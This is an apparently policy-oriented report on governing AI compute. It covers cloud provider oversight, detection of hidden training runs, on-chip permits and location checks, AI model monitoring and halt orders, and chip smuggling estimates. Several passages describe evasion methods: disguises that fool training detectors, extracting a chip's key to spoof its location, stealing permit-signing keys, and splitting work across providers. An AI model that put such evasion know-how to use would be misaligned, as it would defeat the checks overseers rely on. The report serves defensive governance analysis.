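There is no sign yet of a wave of attacks on ordinary people. Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is weak evidence, because the polls surveyed individuals rather than companies or hospitals, and because open-weight models would not have matched Fable 5 by September if they are 6 to 7 months behind.

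Security also improves faster for some defenders than for others. Browser makers can run thousands of copies of a leading model to look for weaknesses, and most users get the fixes automatically. A small hospital may have equipment that nobody updates, and the chip shortage makes checking it with AI more expensive. Attacks on the hospital could therefore get cheaper every year, even as attacks on browsers get harder.

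When the capability needed to cause a particular harm stays the same, a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective each year as methods improve. Suppose that 16 H100s are too few in 2026 to run some dangerous project on a useful scale. If methods improve threefold a year, governments would have to lower the limit to about five H100s in 2027, two in 2028, and less than one in 2029 to have the same effect.

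## What cloud providers can see and shut off

A rack of 72 AI chips costs millions of dollars, so most users rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centers and sells access to them over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that governments can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones. Nobody can recall a chip after it leaves the country, but a provider can cut off a customer at any moment. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the hour.

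### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four jobs for cloud providers. Providers would protect the models on their machines from theft. They would record who rented which chips and for how long, so that investigators could trace an incident back to a customer. They would verify who their customers are and whether those customers are using the chips as declared. They would also enforce rules, for example by refusing to start a large training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

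Heim and colleagues would often have the provider keep the records until an authority has legal grounds to request them. For large training runs, regulators might want providers to report without being asked.

Egan and Heim model the identity check on the ones banks use. A company that wanted a large amount of computing power would hand over proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the name, birth date and nationality of everyone who owns or controls it. The provider would compare these with government registers and sanctions lists, ask what the chips were for, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as a company with no clear source of money.

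Banks' experience with such checks is mixed. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Fighting financial crime cost American institutions about $40.7 billion in 2022, and criminals still hide behind shell companies.

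### What a provider can observe

Providers already collect a good deal of information for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and sorted the information by how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
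| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code, data and model | No | Providers normally do not look |

The provider's most reliable record is the number of chip-hours, which limits how much computation a customer can have done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even with every chip running at peak speed the whole time. The provider can therefore tell from the bill that this customer cannot have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on its chips alone.

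A customer might do part of a training run with one provider and the rest with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total used, since a customer who moves a run between providers still needs a very large cluster at each one.

Some cloud providers make it technically impossible for themselves to see a customer's data by using chips that keep code and data encrypted from everyone but the customer, a technique called confidential computing. The same technology might one day let a customer prove a single fact, such as which safety test a model has passed, without revealing anything else.

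### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, all the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests have no such regular power cycle, because the mix of requests changes at every step. Training also takes about three times as much energy per token as answering requests, because the chips have to work out how to adjust the weights as well as process the text.

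*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against relying on numerical precision to tell training from inference. Training was once thought to need more precise numbers, but developers have trained large models in low-precision formats.

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best-known classifiers (programs that sort jobs into types) could distinguish AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. The researchers who built the classifiers had also run most of the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center.

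Later tests did better and included attempts to evade detection. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their classifier recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. It detected 43 to 87 percent of the hardest disguises, which it had not been trained on and which were designed by someone with access to its inner workings. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or more.

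Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when hidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training and flagged 3.06 percent of innocent activity. If those rates held for whole jobs, and 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were hidden training, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100, along with about 300 innocent jobs. About three out of four flags would be wrong. The provider would have to watch the flagged jobs for longer, or ask the customers about them, before it reported anyone.

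A provider can mostly trust these readings when it is checking on a customer, because the customer controls only the software it runs. A government checking on the provider can't trust them, because the provider owns the machines and can send false readings. The government would need either protections inside the chips or instruments of its own.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and recorded five seconds at a time. They distinguished training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97 percent accuracy. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective mixed small amounts of training into ordinary inference, and a detector that had not been trained on this disguise caught 48 to 88 percent of cases. Adding a check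 for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. But they tested only one chip, and a government could hardly put a probe on every chip in a large data center.

A single meter on the building's power supply would be far more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows the rhythm of training even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes two readings a second, the program found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the program still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a whole day. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more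 compute to train an equally good model.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on a real building. Other jobs whose power use has a similar rhythm would also trigger it. Still, the three studies together suggest that it would be hard to hide a big training run in a monitored data center. They are much less help with detecting running copies, because all three treat inference as benign.

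### Why running copies are harder to police

A classifier that correctly labels a job as inference may still not be much use, because the provider does not see the text that would distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. A thousand copies of a model looking for weaknesses in hospital networks would probably draw power in much the same way as a thousand copies answering customers' questions about parcels.

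Running a model also takes few chips at a time. At peak speed, the 20 H100s that hold Kimi K3 would need more than 150 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would never reach a threshold meant for training. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that affected only a handful of customers, starting at about the compute used to train GPT-4. They left inference out of their scheme. A threshold low enough to cover 20 chips would also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

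Running copies of a model is also easier to split up than training one, because the copies don't need to exchange anything, while sites sharing a training run have to send each other results. Ten accounts with 20 chips each, at ten providers, can do the same work as one account with 200 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a provider's many customers might all be working for one actor.

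Egan and Heim want providers to share information to spot a customer using several names. This would help more against a careless group than against one that uses shell companies or hijacked accounts. The sharing also depends on every provider taking part, and the chip shortage is already pushing small customers toward obscure providers.

Providers can still see how big an operation is. A provider that knows a customer has 500 chips can estimate how many copies the customer could run, and can ask why a two-person company needs that many chips. So identity checks and chip counts seem more promising than classifiers for detecting when someone is running many copies.

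### Renting chips and renting a model

Many customers pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to run a model for them instead of renting chips. They send the company text over the internet, and it has to process every request and answer, so it can see what they do with the model, refuse particular requests and close their accounts.

Monitoring AI closely takes a lot of compute. In August 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its strongest models when they use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. The monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it covers. A cloud provider that watched 1,000 copies this closely would have to set aside enough chips to run about 200 more.

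None of this applies to somebody who rents chips and loads an open-weight model onto them. The provider can close the whole account, which Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible. They judged in 2024 that stopping one particular model was impossible unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data. That could change, as researchers have worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable, in earlier experiments that Gargiulo and Kulp mention.

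Hosts therefore know a lot about what their users do, but may know little about who they are. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic could read what its users typed but had no reliable way to tell which country they came from.

### The law in December 2026

American law does not yet require cloud providers to identify their customers in general. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make them verify the identity of foreign customers, but not American ones. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would also let the department bar certain foreigners from American cloud services, and require providers to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still lists the comments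 as being processed. There is no sign of a final version. President Trump rescinded one of the two executive orders behind the rule in January 2025.

Chinese companies' use of chips abroad has received more attention. Export controls stop them from buying the most advanced American chips, but for years they could rent the same chips in other countries. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that this was generally lawful because the controls covered shipments of goods, software and technology, and a customer who uses a chip remotely receives none of these. New data centers opened to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US government has accused Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, of using Nvidia chips through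 data centers in East Asia.

The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap by authorizing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, to restrict the use of controlled chips over a network. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had still not passed it in late November. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three other chip bills for the annual defense bill, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not name the Remote Access Security Act among them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

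BIS issued an interim rule on remote access without waiting for the Act. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already in place, and operators who already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license.

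The rule also requires suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and whether those customers have Chinese owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center will not provide the information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has gone further and refuses to sell to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

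The rule could be hard to defend in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover computing sold as a service, and that it had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

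A limit of 750 chips is generous for running copies. Scaling up the rough estimate for the draft treaty's 16 H100s gives about 9,000 to 190,000 workers on tasks with short inputs, or about 200 to 5,000 on tasks with long inputs. The limit applies to one data center, or to several that share work, so a company might be able to rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected providers. The rule also applies only to companies based in listed countries, so a criminal group from any other country could rent even 7,500 chips without triggering it.

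### How fast access can end

Cutting off access is quick once someone gives the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, a copy writing 35 tokens per second produces about 900 words.

The decision usually takes longer. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. A thousand copies at the same speed would do about 2,000 hours of human thinking in that time. Half an hour is also long enough to copy Kimi K3 to another data center, and a halt order at the first data center would not stop that copy.

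Detection time varies the most. A classifier can recognize ordinary training within seconds, but detecting a well-disguised run with the power meter might take a day. If a customer is misusing an open-weight model on rented chips, the provider may not find out until a victim or the police contact it. By then the harm would have happened, though the records would still help to find the culprit.

Governments have less practice than companies at making such decisions. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the legal publication Lawfare, this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order followed a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A White House official said the government had first spent hours "begging"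 Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Tech Policy Press reports. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. About two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and both models were back on July 1, according to an October article in Lawfare. If Anthropic could have verified its users' nationality, the order would not have cut off Americans for 19 days.

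The department's legal authority is also unclear here, because using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Congress could settle the matter with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to Goryachev (2026).

The June order worked with a single letter because one company ran both models. To stop people from using Kimi K3, a government would have to send orders to every company that hosts it and every provider that rents out enough chips to run it. Most of those chip providers could not tell which customers were using it.

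## What chips can be made to report or refuse

A cloud provider can only police the chips it runs. Some researchers and lawmakers want hardware to help police other chips, such as those that a company keeps in its own building or that a smuggler has moved abroad. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or around a chip that reports on or restricts its use. It might reveal the chip's location, stop the chip when a permit expires, or block certain kinds of work.

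Most people who design these features want to stop smuggling or large training runs. But a mechanism can replace the scarcity of experts as a limit only if it restricts how many copies of a model somebody can run.

### Timing a reply

Location checks are the closest to ready. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server.

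Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to travel both ways. A chip that replies after t milliseconds is therefore no farther away than

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometers

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia. If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometers of the server, a circle that includes all of peninsular Malaysia and no part of China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A relay in Malaysia would not help a smuggler, because it would have to forward the server's number to Shenzhen and wait for the chip's signature. Radio and laser links through the air are faster than fiber, at about 300 kilometers per millisecond,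 so a cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip delay. The limit would then be 1,200 kilometers, which still rules out China.

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because cables take detours, and network equipment and the signing itself add delay. A reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometers, so it could be in Shenzhen or in a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. The servers therefore have to be fairly near where the chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calculates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer.

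A chip can reply to a landmark server only if it is plugged in, connected to the network and running the right software. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler can also block the server's messages permanently and lose nothing, because the chips calculate just as fast without them.

A chip's failure to reply is still informative if officials have a registry of chips and know which ones should reply. They could then ask the owner for a video tour, which is easy to fake, or send an inspector. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighboring machines regularly confirm that the others are still there, so a thief would have to move the whole group together. But these methods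 can at best show that a chip is missing, and someone still has to find it.

Location checks do not directly limit how many copies of an AI can run. A chip that correctly reports that it is in Malaysia can run as many copies as its memory and speed allow, for anyone who rents it. The checks help only by making it harder for barred buyers to get chips.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

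Nvidia already has a tool that can do some of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 mainly to help data centers keep their chips healthy. The owner installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a service Nvidia runs. On newer chips, the service also checks a signed report from the chip every day to confirm that the chip is genuine and its configuration hasn't been altered. The program can't change any settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia developed a way to estimate a chip's location from these readings and from network delays, but it does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

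At first the tool was optional. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor defense against smuggling, since smugglers would not install it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

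Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or how auditors will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It has not disclosed any penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, which is at most a few percent of the more than 13 million H100 equivalents Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

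The Chip Security Act would require such checks on exported chips. As introduced in May 2025, it required location verification within 180 days. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the government would then have studied stronger features, such as a way to slow a chip down, and could have required them within two years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the bill would not force companies to build in tracking technology or remote shutdown, and that the Commerce Department could waive some of its rules if they threatened American competitiveness. The department would have a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which is broad enough to include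 periodic visits by auditors. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move anything incriminating before they arrive. The department could solve that problem by requiring surprise visits, though the committee's text does not oblige it to. Unlike timing checks, visits also work in data centers with no internet connection.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own location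 tool, so it would find it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill, with few changes, to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland. The defense bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

Even then, the law would let officials locate a chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose something stricter next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that, under this proposal, each advanced chip would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

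### Permits that run out

Researchers call the idea offline licensing, because the chip does not need a constant connection to whoever licenses it. The most detailed design is in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), and Ansari describes its parts. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip generates a random number.
2. The owner sends the number to the licensing authority, over the internet or by hand.
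3. The authority signs it, which turns it into a permit for a certain amount of use.
4. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built into its permanent memory, and adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance shrinks with every calculation. When it reaches zero, the chip stops working.

The random number is new each time, so an owner can't use an old permit again or copy one from another chip.

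Petrie would put thousands of these locks on every chip, each controlling a different piece of essential circuitry, so that defeating one would not unlock the chip. Each lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. A milder scheme, from the research organization RAND, would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when its permit expired. Two thousand chips with expired permits would then calculate only as fast as 20 licensed ones. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, under the name Intel On Demand.

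This mechanism does limit running copies, because the allowance falls whether the chip is training a model or running one. Suppose the authority gives an H100 an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP. The allowance would last about two months at 20 percent of peak speed, which is typical when running a model. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion FLOP per token, so the allowance covers 4.8 billion tokens. If a day of office work takes 7 to 30 million tokens, as in the higher estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, each chip could do roughly 160 to 690 days of work, or half that if the authority halved the allowance.

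That makes a permit something like a ration of labor, but operators who find more efficient methods get more work out of the same permit. The authority would therefore have to keep lowering the allowance, as with any other fixed limit on chips.

A permit, like a power meter, does not show what the copies are doing. The authority can only decide who gets permits, so it needs to know who owns each chip and who is renting it. A cloud company with a valid permit could rent its chips to a customer who would have been refused a permit. Offline licensing lets the authority cut off users of chips that no provider controls, much as a provider can cut off its own customers, but the authority still has to check identities.

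### Slow links between chips

Another proposal leaves each chip at full speed but restricts how fast it can exchange data. One version would let chips communicate freely inside an approved group, or pod, but limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. This version originated in a request for comment from BIS, the American export control agency.

A rough calculation shows why this would hurt training. Each training step produces one correction per weight, so a model with a trillion weights produces about 2 terabytes of corrections at two bytes each. If a pod is a rack of 72 chips that share the sending equally, each chip has to send 28 gigabytes, which takes 28 seconds at the limit. A whole step in an ordinary large run takes about a second, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

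Copies of a model exchange very little data while running. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second produces about 150 bytes of text per second, so a link of 1 gigabyte per second could carry the output of more than 6 million copies. The limit makes no practical difference if the model fits inside one pod. A larger model would be harder to run, but operators could probably divide it by layers and pass only the intermediate results between pods, which is far less data than the corrections in training.

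So the limit fails the test, and it may not hold back training for long either. With a method like DiLoCo, sites combine their results only every few hundred steps. The 28-second exchange might then happen once every 500 seconds and slow the run by about 6 percent. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would stop leading-edge training but still permit ordinary scientific computing.

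### A second processor that checks the rules

Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in 2025, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through a second, smaller processor, and a tamper-resistant case would enclose them both. This guarantee processor could check a job against a set of rules before letting it run. The rules would be software, so governments could change them after the chip is sold.

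According to Ansari, such a processor might verify how much computation a job used, which data a model was trained on, where the chip is, and the conditions under which a model is running. It might also prove that something did not happen, by accounting for all of the chip's computation. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would base it on open-source designs so that suspicious buyers could inspect them for hidden functions.

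Of the four mechanisms, only this one might limit copies according to what they are. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists two relevant uses of such hardware. One is to cap computation for "unattested" jobs, those that have not proved cryptographically what they are, so that anything other than an approved model would run slowly. The other, single-instance enforcement, would limit a model to one running copy, so that nobody could secretly deploy it on a large scale.

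Either would make the scarcity of chips more like the past scarcity of experts. But the processor has to recognize a model, usually by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a list of forbidden models would be easy to evade. A list of permitted models would be much harder to evade, but it would slow down the many researchers and companies that adapt open-weight models. Ansari cites Puri's similar warning that caps low enough to stop attacks using small models would also disrupt a lot of academic and business work.

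Nobody has published an estimate of how much the design would slow down the AI chip by routing all its traffic through another processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by purpose (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means engineers know how to build the mechanism but have not finished. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. Some mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is closer to ready than a secure one.

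Ansari did not rate how well the mechanisms limit running copies, so the last column gives this report's assessment for those that involve chips directly.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Limits running copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location checks | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | No |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | No |
| Meter that counts a chip's calculations | Requires R&D | Only with a cap |
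| Expiring permits and off switches | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Yes, perhaps by type of job |
| Speed limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative | Hardly |
| Approval by several parties before a training run | Speculative | No |

The mechanisms that Ansari rates as currently deployable include cloud providers' records, power meters, inspections and export controls, but no new chip features. The immature mechanisms that a treaty would need most include on-chip meters, off switches and proof of training. For proof of training, a chip would regularly save a fingerprint of the weights, and inspectors could rerun part of the training to see whether the result matched. This would help verify a limit on training but would reveal nothing about copies of a finished model.

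These ratings are Ansari's judgments, based on other people's publications, and where sources disagreed Ansari took the more pessimistic one. Some of the necessary parts already exist. For example, the H100 has counters that track its calculations, and a manufacturer could adapt them cheaply. But these counters were designed for finding faults and can be accessed through the chip's control software, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined owner.

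Time may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If development started in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, factories outside the control of the United States and its allies might be making competitive chips without these mechanisms.

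Ansari also observes that researchers have mostly designed these mechanisms for training and have not produced a comprehensive plan for governing inference. This gap matters more for limiting copies than any single rating does.

### Chips already sold and chips taken apart

Manufacturers can't add a lock to the circuits of a chip that is already in a data center. They can offer new software, but only willing owners will install it. Some software features also don't work on older chips. Fleet Intelligence, for example, can check the authenticity of Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

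Older chips, which lack the lock, would fairly quickly become a small share of the world's computing power. If every chip sold from the start of 2027 needed a permit (much earlier than anyone could manage) and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the older chips' share would fall to about 6 percent by the end of 2029, even if none of them broke. But that 6 percent would still amount to around 53 million H100-equivalents, as much as everything in use today. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year in the meantime, those chips could run 27 times as many copies of an AI with a given ability as they can now. So although they would matter less and less in a race to train the largest model, they would become more useful to anyone who only wanted to run one.

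Owners can also attack the locks on new chips. Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid rules or fees would mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can handle much of that. Well-funded criminal groups might attack the hardware selectively, for example by disturbing a chip's power supply so that a check fails. Governments with specialized laboratories could open chips and alter their circuits. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its secret key. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to answer landmark servers for a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests.

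Ansari argues that locks don't have to be perfect, because even a government could hardly open thousands of chips one at a time. Designers would also aim to make any tampering by a state leave traces that inspectors could find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals.

That argument works well for training but much less well for running copies. A developer who needs 20,000 chips for a training run can't alter each one by hand, but a group that wants to run Kimi K3 needs only 20 H100s or six B300s. If altering one chip took a skilled person a week, altering six would take six weeks. Inspectors also wouldn't check the group's chips, because it never declared them.

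### An off switch as a target

A mechanism that can disable a smuggled chip can also disable one in a hospital. In August 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Beijing's worry is understandable, because a country that runs its banks and factories on chips that need foreign permits gives a foreign government a way to shut those banks and factories down. Even if China doesn't believe such a switch exists today, the possibility is enough reason to start buying Huawei's chips instead.

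Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill requires no such thing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The supporters have the stronger argument on location checks. Signing a random number does not give anyone control of the chip, and the companies, rather than the government, would show where their chips are. The clause does not answer a different objection from American trade groups. They expect mandatory tracking to put off foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

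But the reply covers only the mechanism that does not interrupt running copies. Expiring permits are designed to act as an off switch, so Nvidia's objection fully applies to them. Publishing the design would answer the complaint about secrecy, but an attacker could still steal the authority's key for signing permits. The thief could then issue unlimited permits to anyone, and the manufacturer might have to replace the chips because the matching key is in each chip's permanent memory. An attacker could also force the authority offline until everyone's permits expired.

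Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve permits, so that no government could decide alone. This might reassure China, depending on which governments were in the group. It would also let each member use its approval to bargain. No one has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

The length of a permit matters as much as who signs it. If permits last a day, the authority can stop a criminal group within a day, but a successful attack on the authority would shut down hospitals' chips just as quickly. Three-month permits would give the hospitals plenty of time to wait for a repair, but they would also let the criminals keep their copies running for up to three months after the authority decided to stop them.

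## Smuggled chips and hidden data centers

AI chips do not yet need a permit to run, so a government that wants to keep them from someone has to ban the sale and catch violators. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips. This is the only large test so far, and an unusually hard one, because China has far more money and companies than any criminal group, and reselling the banned chips is legal there.

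### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates both how many leave the legal supply chain and how many reach users in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Epoch AI collected the smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 that appear in indictments and news investigations. They add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up most of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of steering $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

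Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI adjusts the total downward. It then adjusts upward for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption is that investigators and journalists detect 25 percent of smuggling, with a 90 percent interval from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end). This guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent).

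The estimate depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. Suppose 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases arrived. If investigators detect 10 percent of all smuggling, the true total is 1.5 million. At 25 percent it is 600,000, and at 80 percent it is about 190,000. Epoch AI's own simulation using this method gives a median of 530,000.

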